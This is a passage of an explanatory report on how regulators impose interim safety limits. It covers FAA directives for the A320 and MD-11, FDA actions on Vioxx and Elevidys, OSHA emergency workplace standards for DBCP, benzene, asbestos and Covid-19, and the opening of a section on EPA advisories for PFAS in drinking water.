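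The FAA issued a matching order on the same day, saving time by adopting EASA's text with a few exceptions under an agreement between the two authorities. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counts 2,007 A320-family aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. It estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, or about $140,000 in total for those 550, excluding parts. The Federal Register version appeared 38 days after the emergency order, later than the usual 30, but the delay mattered little because the emergency order already bound known owners.

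Going back to an earlier version worked because the new one had apparently introduced the hazard. Airlines had long flown with the old computer, so regulators did not have to trust an untested repair. A rollback would not have helped the 737 MAX, which had MCAS from the start. It also removes any improvements made in the newer version.

EASA later revised the order without haste, publishing a draft on 16 April 2026, taking comments for two weeks and issuing the final version on 8 July. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the ban on the faulty version but now lets airlines replace older computers with newer ones that do not share the fault.

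Regulators issued the MD-11 order without knowing what had caused the accident or having a repair ready. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed into an industrial area, killing the three crew and 11 people on the ground. Another person died of their injuries 51 days later, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate aircraft.

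UPS and FedEx had already parked their MD-11s when the FAA acted on 8 November, according to Michigan Public (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) banned further flight until operators had inspected each aircraft and made any necessary repairs using a method the agency approved. Investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off, so nobody could say what inspectors should look for, and in practice the rule grounded the aircraft with no end date. Even flights to a repair base needed special approval. The FAA said it had no definitive data for estimating the cost.

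Six days later, on the day the Federal Register published the first version, the agency extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, older related models whose engines hang from the wing in a similar way.

Inspections soon confirmed that the hazard went beyond one aircraft. UPS examined its 26 remaining MD-11s and found a broken bearing ring, the part at the centre of the investigation, on three of them. It retired the whole fleet. In April 2026 Morgan McGarvey, a member of Congress from Kentucky, urged the FAA to ground the type permanently. The agency instead approved a return procedure from Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* (Kulisch, 2026) reports that airlines had to replace a structural component before flying the aircraft again and must inspect it more often.

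FedEx returned its first MD-11s to commercial service on 10 May 2026, six months after the order. About six weeks later, it had four flying and expected another 25 back before the last quarter of the year, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026). It plans to retire them all by 2032. On 1 December 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported that the company had ordered new Boeing freighters.

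### What makes the system quick

The FAA knows the owner and model of every aircraft on the US register. It could therefore send the MD-11 order directly to the people who had to obey it and start enforcing the order before publishing it. The FAA could also count the affected aircraft, which helps to estimate what a rule will cost and whom it will disrupt.

A narrow remedy also saves time. The A320 order named the faulty computer by part number, so airlines could use their records to find the affected aircraft and leave the rest alone. When engineers have no such remedy, the regulator can still keep the aircraft on the ground, where it is safe. Grounding is expensive, but the MD-11s were a small share of the UPS and FedEx fleets. Grounding a type that carries a large part of a country's passengers would be a much harder decision.

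The duty to report defects should let regulators act before people die. It worked for the A320, where a descent of a few seconds led to a worldwide order within a month, but it failed for the MD-11. In 2002, 23 years before the UPS crash, Boeing received its first report of the fault that brought the aircraft down, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which covers an NTSB hearing in May 2026.

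An MD-11's engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. At one point where the pylon joins the wing, a bolt passes through a round bearing held by two metal lugs. The bearing's outer ring could crack along a groove cut for lubricant, and a cracked ring put uneven loads on the lugs. Boeing knew this but calculated that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine, and in the accident both lugs broke.

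In 2007 mechanics found a broken bearing ring and a cracked lug on an MD-11 that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing reported the bearing failure to the FAA as "not a safety issue". An FAA adviser testified that the cracked lug never entered the reporting process, and that the agency might well have decided differently if it had. Boeing redesigned the bearing and in 2008 recommended the new one to airlines in a service letter, a format normally reserved for routine information. The letter did not mention cracked lugs, and UPS decided after reading it that no action was needed.

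The manufacturer's earlier warning should have raised more concern. McDonnell Douglas had called failures of this bearing ring a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, a former crash investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Investigators eventually found ten earlier bearing failures. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two reported to both, and had reported one to neither, so each organisation saw only part of the pattern. Such patterns are also easy to miss because Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year. About half of these concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives.

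The missing evidence also helped to loosen a limit. In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone the first specialised inspection of the lugs and other critical parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. It supported the request with a calculation of how long the metal should last, although one lug had already cracked after less than a quarter of that many flights. The FAA approved the request. Under the agency's current process, several similar failures would each lead to a separate case, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review.

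## Medicines after approval, from label warnings to withdrawal

Unlike grounding an aircraft, withdrawing a medicine can leave patients in pain or without any treatment. Medicines regulators therefore use several measures short of a ban, and they often have to choose among them while experts still disagree about whether the medicine caused the suspected harm.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it also approves a label that sets out the medicine's uses, doses and known risks. The label acts as the agreed safety limit. Manufacturers may promote a drug only for the uses on its label, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other uses.

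### What approval trials miss

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in such a trial, and one that takes two years to develop cannot appear.

Trials also tend to enrol healthier people than doctors later treat. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) report that about 1.5 patients per 1,000 had a heart attack each year in the comparison groups of trials of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's public insurance programme, the rate was eight times higher. If Vioxx slightly more than doubled the risk in both populations, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 trial patients, but one for every 70 patients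 in Tennessee.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, to measure how often safety problems emerged after approval. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% of the medicines had at least one new safety event, and that the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals.

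The study left out ordinary label changes, so it understates how often new evidence altered a limit. It also counted warnings that the FDA later removed. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a much higher figure for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 69% had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the gap comes from a broader definition of a safety action, since 33 of the 52 drugs gained a new entry in the label's warnings section but only 6 gained a boxed warning.

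### From a safety notice to a withdrawal

Regulators can respond to a new hazard in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety notice | Alerts doctors and patients without changing the approval | Elevidys, June 2025 |
| Label change | Alters the approved uses, doses or warnings | Vioxx, April 2002 |
| Boxed warning | Puts the gravest risks in a box at the top of the label | Elevidys, November 2025 |
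| Restricted distribution | Limits supply to certified doctors, pharmacies or enrolled patients | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects |
| Suspension | Stops sales while the regulator decides whether to end the approval | Phenformin, 1977 |
| Withdrawal | Removes the medicine from the market | Vioxx, September 2004 |

Until 2007 the FDA had to negotiate most label changes. FDA official Sandra Kweder told a Senate committee that the agency could not dictate a label's contents and that it had taken more than a year to agree on new heart-risk wording for Vioxx, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*.

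The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA power to order label changes based on new safety information. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. Discussions can last another 30 days, after which the FDA has 15 days to issue an order and the company has 15 days to submit the change. The process should take about three months, and the FDA can shorten it when public health requires.

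The Act also lets the FDA restrict a medicine's distribution and require companies to study a suspected serious risk after approval. These studies matter more as approvals speed up. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that fast approval routes often accept fewer and shorter trials, and that research has linked faster approval to more safety problems later.

In the European Union, a member state or the European Commission can start an urgent procedure when new evidence might justify suspending a medicine or restricting its use. The safety committee of the European Medicines Agency then has 60 days to make a recommendation. In the meantime, a member state can suspend the medicine on its own territory if urgent action is needed to protect public health, but it must give its reasons to the Commission, the agency and the other member states by the next working day.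 The national suspension lasts only until the EU has reviewed the case and made a final decision.

The agency took a temporary measure of this kind in May 2025, when it told doctors not to give Ixchiq, a new vaccine against chikungunya, to people aged 65 and over while it examined reports of serious illness. It decided in July to lift the restriction.

### Vioxx and the missing placebo

Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in 1999 as a painkiller meant to cause fewer ulcers than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen. The older drugs block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other, COX-2. An estimated 80 million people took it.

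The VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) harmed the stomach and upper gut less than naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. Each year, 0.6 per 100 patients on Vioxx had severe bleeding or another serious complication of the stomach or upper gut, compared with 1.4 per 100 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, there were about 8 fewer serious complications and 4 more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

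Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck had a reason to favour the second explanation, because naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping, as aspirin does. But Vioxx suppresses a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots, so it was also plausible that Vioxx caused heart attacks. The VIGOR paper presented the result as a lower rate of heart attacks with naproxen.

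In the trial, the heart attack rate was four times as high with Vioxx as with naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to produce that difference. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found a reduction of only 14%, which would make the Vioxx rate just 1.16 times as high. This is strong evidence that naproxen was not the whole explanation, but all except one of those studies appeared in 2002 or later.

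The published paper also understated the difference in heart attack rates between Vioxx and naproxen. Its rate for Vioxx corresponds to 17 heart attacks. A Merck memo that emerged during a lawsuit in 2005 showed that at least two of the authors had known about all 20 heart attacks more than four months before publication. With all 20 included, the rate for Vioxx was five times that for naproxen.

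The label took 22 months to change. According to Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired a hearing on the case, Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000, an advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, and the new label appeared on 11 April 2002. The change was weak because the FDA put the heart-attack figures under "Precautions" rather than in the more prominent "Warnings" section. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the same hearing that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, and argued that the agency should have banned that dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004).

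Another interim measure would have been a temporary restriction on prescribing Vioxx to people with a history of heart disease or stroke that would normally call for aspirin. Only 4% of VIGOR's patients had such a history, yet they accounted for 38% of those who had heart attacks, so the restriction could have removed much of the danger while a placebo trial determined the cause. It would have affected a much larger share of patients outside the trial, since over 40% of Vioxx users in the Tennessee programme had a history of cardiovascular disease. These patients could have taken other painkillers, though some would have faced a higher risk of stomach bleeding.

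### The withdrawal and the argument about hindsight

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug could stop growths in the bowel from returning, and compared it with a placebo for up to three years. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on Vioxx, against 26 among 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for the time each patient spent in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high with Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The dose was 25 milligrams, half that in VIGOR.

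The trial's monitoring board alerted Merck on 23 September 2004, according to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide seven days later.

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues argued that it should have happened several years earlier. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the overall estimate after each one. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. The risk of heart attack with Vioxx was 2.30 times that in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials hardly changed the estimate.

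In *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (Moan, 2005), Merck's Norwegian branch objected that the analysis had combined data that could not properly be pooled. It quoted the Swedish medicines regulator, which had concluded that no controlled data before APPROVe showed a difference between Vioxx and placebo. Carné and Cruz (2005), who had no part in Merck's defence, also called the analysis unfair in *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*. They pointed out that the analysis drew most of its weight from VIGOR and so could not rule out the naproxen explanation. They added that regulators never decide on pooled trials alone.

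The meta-analysis supports the Swedish regulator's point. In the trials against placebo, the estimated risk with Vioxx was 1.04 times as high as with placebo, or practically equal. But the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so the trials were too small to rule out a threefold increase or to show that Vioxx was safe.

A later study avoided the naproxen problem by pooling data on individual patients from 30 placebo-controlled trials, some of them unpublished. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reports that in the trials completed by December 2000, the rate of deaths and clot-related events was 2.18 times as high with Vioxx as with placebo, although there were so few events that chance could explain the difference. The estimate fell to 1.35 by June 2001, then rose to 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004. Merck replied in The Irish Times' *'Nothing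 is more important than patient safety'* that the researchers had counted events long after patients stopped taking the drug, and that its own regular analyses had shown no increase over placebo.

The early evidence therefore justified a restriction and a proper placebo trial more clearly than a permanent ban. A 2.3-fold estimate with a lower bound of 1.22 is far above the threshold for acting when patients have other painkillers. The later estimates fell from 2.18 to 1.35 in six months, which shows why Carné and Cruz were wary of treating the answer as settled in 2000.

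FDA investigators estimated that, between 1999 and 2003, Vioxx caused more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States that patients would have avoided on a similar drug, celecoxib. That is about 500 a month. The estimate comes from an observational study and is uncertain, but even if the true rate were a fifth of that, there would have been more than 2,000 cases in the 22 months before the label changed.

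### Elevidys in 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Doctors give a single infusion of a modified virus carrying a gene for a shortened muscle protein. Patients cannot stop the treatment after the infusion, so a tighter safety limit protects only those who have not yet had it.

In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, disclosed that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who could not walk after the second death, and the FDA (2025) announced in June that it was investigating. The two deaths were stronger evidence than dozens of heart attacks were with Vioxx, because acute liver failure is very rare in teenagers, whereas many older people with arthritis have heart attacks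 whatever painkiller they take.

In July Sarepta said it had agreed to the FDA's request for a boxed warning. News then emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On Friday 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying it had seen no new danger in patients who could still walk, but it agreed on Monday 21 July and halted shipments the following evening. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments for patients who could walk should resume. It had meanwhile investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys was not responsible.

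A long pause would have been harmful to these patients. Many had no comparable treatment, and a boy who lost the ability to walk while he waited might no longer qualify. Vioxx patients, by contrast, could switch to another painkiller the same day. The partial resumption kept the restriction for the group of patients in which the deaths had occurred and lifted it for the group in which the evidence of harm was weaker.

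The FDA announced the permanent label change on 14 November 2025, about four months after the request for a boxed warning. The new label carries that warning and limits Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. The FDA also required Sarepta to study the risk of serious liver injury further, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). The delay exposed few patients to the known hazard because Sarepta had stopped the riskiest use in June.

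At the start of 2026, Elevidys was on sale in the United States under those limits. The FDA has also let Sarepta test whether adding sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, protects the liver in about 25 Elevidys patients who cannot walk. The trial could produce evidence that justifies loosening the limit, while general sales to the patients at greatest risk remain stopped.

### Why regulators seldom order a withdrawal

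US law lets the health secretary take a drug off the market by suspending its approval immediately upon finding an "imminent hazard" to public health. The company gets a hearing afterwards. The secretary must make this decision personally rather than delegate it to the FDA.

Secretaries have apparently used this power only once, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. A consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for a suspension on 22 April 1977, according to the court's *Memorandum and Order*. Secretary Joseph Califano agreed on 25 July and gave manufacturers up to 90 days to end general sales. According to Quimbee's *Forsham v. Califano*, he did so because other countries had banned the drug, several diabetes clinics had stopped using it, the FDA had recommended withdrawal, and studies suggested that it could cause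 several deaths a month.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the order. In *Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran, 1977), the judge let the order stand on 25 October, about six months after the petition. Although the suspension was an emergency measure, it took far longer than an airworthiness directive, partly because diabetics needed time to change to another treatment.

The same group later sought a ban on two anti-inflammatory painkillers, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. Secretary Margaret Heckler refused and chose label changes that would make the drugs a last resort, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. The FDA has a separate power to suspend the licences of vaccines and gene therapies. It suspended the licence of the vaccine Ixchiq in August 2025, a month after its European counterpart decided to relax the vaccine's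 age restriction.

The ordinary process for forcing a withdrawal can take years because the company has the right to contest the evidence at a hearing. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a trial found no benefit, and issued its final decision in April 2023. A request to the company can work in days if the company agrees, as happened with Elevidys.

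Companies often have reasons to agree to withdraw a drug. Doctors may stop prescribing it after a serious warning, so the remaining sales may not justify the legal risk. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) confirms that the agency did not require Merck to withdraw Vioxx. According to PBS (2004), Merck believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but it withdrew it, citing the alternatives available to patients and the questions raised by the APPROVe trial. Its shares fell 27%, and by late 2005 it faced about 9,200 lawsuits in the United States. If Merck had kept selling Vioxx after APPROVe, later patients could have argued that the company already had placebo-controlled evidence of the danger.

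## Emergency workplace standards in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, can issue binding rules immediately, much as the FAA can. It issued only 11 such rules between 1971 and 2021, and none from 1984 to 2020. Courts had blocked several of the early ones, and OSHA came to doubt that it could gather the evidence judges wanted.

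### How an emergency temporary standard works

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard only if it finds that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and that the standard is necessary to protect them. In *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, a report for Congress, Szymendera (2022) notes that neither the Act nor any regulation defines grave danger.

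The standard binds employers as soon as OSHA publishes it, without prior comment or a hearing. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent rule, which OSHA must issue within six months after taking comments in the usual way.

That deadline was demanding but achievable in the 1970s. Five emergency standards from that decade survived in whole or in part, and OSHA replaced each with a permanent rule within a year. New laws and court decisions then added steps to the ordinary procedure. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that OSHA standards issued from 1981 to 2010 took more than seven years on average, including 39 months between the published proposal and the final rule.

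### The first nine standards

| Year | Hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | Nobody challenged it |
| 1973 | Organophosphate pesticides | Court struck it down |
| 1973 | 14 carcinogens | Court upheld it for 12 and struck it down for 2 |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | Nobody challenged it |
| 1976 | Commercial diving | Court suspended it |
| 1977 | Benzene | Court suspended it |
| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | Nobody challenged it |
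| 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Court refused to suspend it |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Court suspended it, then struck it down |

The 1973 pesticide standard failed because the evidence for it was weak. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Past Battles Mean for OSHA’s Covid Vaccine Plan* (2021), OSHA had relied heavily on a Senate report about the misuse of pesticides in general and could not show that these particular pesticides put farm workers in grave danger. The two carcinogens dropped from the other 1973 standard had caused cancer in rodents, but nobody had shown that they did so in people. The diving companies argued that many of the provisions were impossible or too expensive to comply with.

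### DBCP, a standard that held

DBCP kills worms that attack pineapples, bananas and other crops. In 1961 company toxicologists published experiments in which it shrank rats' testicles, and they recommended keeping workplace air below 1 part per million (ppm). Bingham and Monforton report in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* that almost nobody checked whether this limit was safe for workers. Eula Bingham headed OSHA when the answer emerged.

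In July 1977 several men at a chemical plant in Lathrop, California, told one another over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm tests for seven workers, and all seven appeared sterile. Investigators then measured 0.29 to 0.43 ppm of DBCP in the air, less than half the recommended maximum. Of 13 men in the production area, nine had no sperm and the other four had very low counts.

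The plant used dibromochloropropane (DBCP) and two other chemicals, all of which had damaged the testicles or sperm of animals. Government researchers from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) therefore looked for workers exposed to one of the other two chemicals but not to DBCP. These workers had normal sperm, according to Finklea (1977), in *NIOSH Testimony on Dibromochloropropane*. Dow and Shell, the main manufacturers of DBCP, stopped production while they tested their own workers.

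The union petitioned OSHA on 23 August, and OSHA issued the emergency standard 17 days later. The permanent rule, which set a limit of 1 part per billion, followed on 11 March 1978, almost exactly on the six-month deadline. The National Peach Council objected that workers who wanted no more children could volunteer for the jobs, but nobody mounted an effective legal challenge.

OSHA had unusually good evidence because the harm was common, easy to measure, and had already happened. NIOSH director Finklea praised the speed of the response but pointed out that the animal results had been published 16 years earlier.

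### Benzene and "significant risk"

OSHA's benzene standard of the same year rested partly on a mistake. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. NIOSH researchers had found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, where they would have expected 1.4. Their report suggested that the air had generally contained no more than 15 ppm of benzene, close to the legal limit of 10. OSHA responded with an emergency limit of 1 ppm, but a federal appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect.

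The mistake was discovered at the hearings on the permanent rule. The researchers had relied on a 1946 document that described the air at one plant as "safe", which then meant anything up to 100 ppm. Five of the seven dead had worked at the other plant, where inspectors in 1948 had found well over 100 ppm, and up to 1,000 ppm in places. The NIOSH witnesses agreed that their study did not prove a fivefold risk at 10 to 15 ppm.

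OSHA adopted the limit of 1 ppm anyway. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to require the lowest level industry could achieve. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA must first show that the existing limit more likely than not leaves workers facing a "significant risk". He set no numerical threshold, but wrote that a one in a billion chance of death is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance significant.

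OSHA might have been able to meet this test. Industry witnesses had estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would kill at most two in 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career that is

(2 ÷ 30,000) × (45 ÷ 6) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000,

which is half of Stevens's upper reference point. But OSHA had rejected the industry's calculation and offered none of its own. The president of the oil industry's trade group welcomed the ruling as a defence of "scientific facts rather than pure speculation", according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015).

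Stevens also suggested that if OSHA set the limit at 5 ppm, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to lower levels, and the results would give it grounds to tighten the limit later.

### Asbestos and the six-month window

OSHA issued its first emergency standard in 1971, cutting the asbestos limit from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air to 5. It lowered the limit to 2 in 1976 through the ordinary procedure. On 4 November 1983 it issued another emergency standard, which cut the limit to 0.5.

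OSHA based the decision on 11 existing studies, covering about 53,000 workers, and not on a new one. From their combined results, it calculated that the lower limit would save 64 lives per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. Six months is one-ninetieth of such a career. After accounting for workers' actual exposure, OSHA estimated that six months of the rule would save 210 lives, or 80 if it left out workers whose employers were already breaking the old limit. These were workers who would otherwise develop cancer years later because of their exposure during those six months.

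Asbestos manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the emergency standard in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984). The judges did not require new information, scientific certainty or actual deaths to justify such a standard. They accepted that a risk to 80 lives could be a grave danger, but they doubted OSHA's estimate. OSHA expected to save 57 of those lives in drywall construction, yet its own data showed that three-quarters of the workers there were already exposed to less asbestos than the new limit allowed. Excluding those workers reduced the estimate to about 40.

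The judges were also wary of using studies of long-term exposure to estimate the risk over six months, especially as the public had not had a chance to criticise the calculation. OSHA had at first given the judges only seven expert reviews, and they learned from the manufacturers that there were unfavourable ones too.

The court also did not think the standard was necessary. Most employers would have complied by handing out respirators, which existing rules already required for the dustiest work. OSHA's lawyer replied that the agency could not enforce the respirator rule in construction unless inspectors had measured the air. The judges did not accept fear of losing a court case as a reason to use an emergency power.

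Finally, OSHA wanted the court to count at least a year of benefits, because ordinary rulemaking is slow. The court counted only six months and said the agency could not use emergency standards as a stopgap. OSHA later lowered the limit through ordinary rulemaking. In 1988 a different appeals court upheld its finding of significant risk, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* (1988). That court also accepted OSHA's assumption that people work for 45 years.

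### Whether a slow-acting hazard can qualify

In principle it can, since the Fifth Circuit counted deaths that would come long after the six months were over. The difficulty is that six months of exposure causes only a small part of the harm. Suppose that N workers are exposed at the old limit and that a lower one would reduce each worker's lifetime risk of death by r. Six months of the lower limit then saves about

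N × r ÷ 90 lives.

Saving 80 lives in six months requires N × r to be 7,200. For asbestos, where r was 0.064, that means 112,500 workers, all exposed at the old limit. If r is one in a thousand, it means 7.2 million workers. A hazard can therefore justify a permanent rule under the benzene test and still cause far fewer than 80 deaths in six months. OSHA could argue that a smaller number is grave enough, because the Fifth Circuit left that question open.

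The problem with the evidence would be harder to fix. Studies of slow hazards usually cover years of exposure, so estimating the risk over six months requires the kind of extrapolation that the judges distrusted. They said they would trust it more after public comment, which an emergency standard skips. OSHA could address this by publishing its risk calculations for criticism before it needs them. It would also have to show that enforcing the existing rules would not be enough.

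Emergency standards for two other carcinogens, vinyl chloride and acrylonitrile, did take effect in the 1970s. OSHA issued the vinyl chloride standard within weeks of learning that exposure had killed workers, though, and nobody challenged it. In the acrylonitrile case, the court only refused to suspend the standard.

Counting only the six-month window also understates the benefit of an emergency standard. If OSHA meets its deadline for the permanent rule, workers are protected for as long as the ordinary procedure would have taken. OSHA's lawyer said that procedure would take a year for asbestos, which doubles the benefit to 160 lives by OSHA's estimate, or about 80 by the court's. At the later average of 39 months, the benefit would be 520 or 260 lives. The court worried that this argument would apply to almost any slow rulemaking, so OSHA could skip prior public comment whenever it liked.

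### The Covid-19 standards

OSHA stopped using its power to issue emergency standards after 1983 because it struggled to compile the evidence the law required, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012). Researchers had linked diacetyl, a butter flavouring used in microwave popcorn, to a serious lung disease, and in 2006 unions asked for an emergency standard on it. OSHA thought it might be able to prove grave danger, but food companies were already cutting back on diacetyl, which made it harder to prove that a standard was necessary.

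Virginia, which runs its own workplace safety programme, adopted an emergency Covid-19 standard in July 2020. The federal regulator, OSHA, issued its first emergency Covid-19 standard on 21 June 2021, more than a year into the pandemic. It had planned to cover all industries but, after pressure from business groups, applied the rule only to healthcare, where most employers were already taking the required precautions. OSHA withdrew nearly all of the standard on 27 December because it had not written a permanent rule within six months. It was still taking comments on a permanent rule in March 2022.

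The second Covid-19 standard, issued on 5 November 2021, applied to employers with at least 100 workers, which together employed about 84 million people. Workers had to be vaccinated, or else wear a mask and take a weekly test. OSHA estimated that this would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, about 80 times its figure for asbestos. Twenty-seven states and many employers sued. One appeals court suspended the rule the day after OSHA issued it, another reinstated it in December, and the Supreme Court suspended it again on 13 January 2022 by six votes to three. OSHA withdrew it 12 days later.

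The Supreme Court dispute was over whether OSHA had the authority to issue such a rule. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, the majority held that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate dangers at work, but that Covid-19 was a "universal risk". They added that a vaccination, unlike other safety measures, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". OSHA could still write targeted rules for jobs with a particular risk of infection. The majority declined to weigh the lives saved against the costs, which they considered a matter for elected officials.

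The three dissenting justices answered that the Act covers "new hazards" and does not require them to be specific to work. Their reading fits the wording better, and OSHA already limits noise, which is also common outside work. But the majority objected partly to the scale of the rule, and might have upheld a narrower one.

### Were the courts too strict?

The benzene case is the best argument for strictness. If the emergency limit had taken effect, employers would have started paying to meet it because of a misread document, a mistake that public hearings uncovered within months. OSHA estimated that the permanent version would require an investment of about $266 million to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. The asbestos case also gave judges a reason to be suspicious, since OSHA had initially kept the unfavourable reviews out of the record.

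GAO found that strict judicial review was one reason ordinary standards take so long, so the courts had made both ordinary and emergency standards harder to issue. OSHA estimated that a limit recommended in 1974 for silica, a dust that damages the lungs, would prevent 60 deaths a year. A witness before the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, expected the rule to take until 2015, by which time the delay would have led to nearly 2,500 deaths. Yet the Fifth Circuit counted only deaths prevented within six months, so an emergency standard for silica could have been credited with preventing only 30.

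The courts were right to insist on evidence that critics had been able to examine. Counting only six months of harm is harder to defend now that permanent rules take years. Congress could let OSHA count the harm over the time a permanent rule would realistically take.

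## Provisional limits for PFAS in drinking water

OSHA's emergency workplace standards bind employers immediately, so they have to withstand legal challenges. EPA has an easier but weaker option for drinking water. If a substance has no binding limit, EPA can publish an unenforceable health advisory, which gives a concentration at or below which it expects no harm. Between 2009 and 2022, EPA issued three sets of advisories for the industrial chemicals PFOA and PFOS, and the advisory level for PFOA fell by a factor of 100,000.

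The figures are in parts per trillion (ppt). One ppt is a nanogram per litre, or about 2.5 milligrams in an Olympic swimming pool.

| Year | Type of limit | PFOA (ppt) | PFOS (ppt) | Main health evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Provisional advisory | 400 | 200 | Mice and monkeys | No |
| 2016 | Lifetime advisory | 70 for both together | 70 for both together | Young of exposed mice and rats | No |
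| 2022 | Interim lifetime advisory | 0.004 | 0.02 | Children's response to vaccines | No |
| 2024 | Maximum contaminant level | 4 | 4 | Human studies, and rats for PFOS and cancer | Yes, with compliance due by 2029 |

### Why the evidence came late

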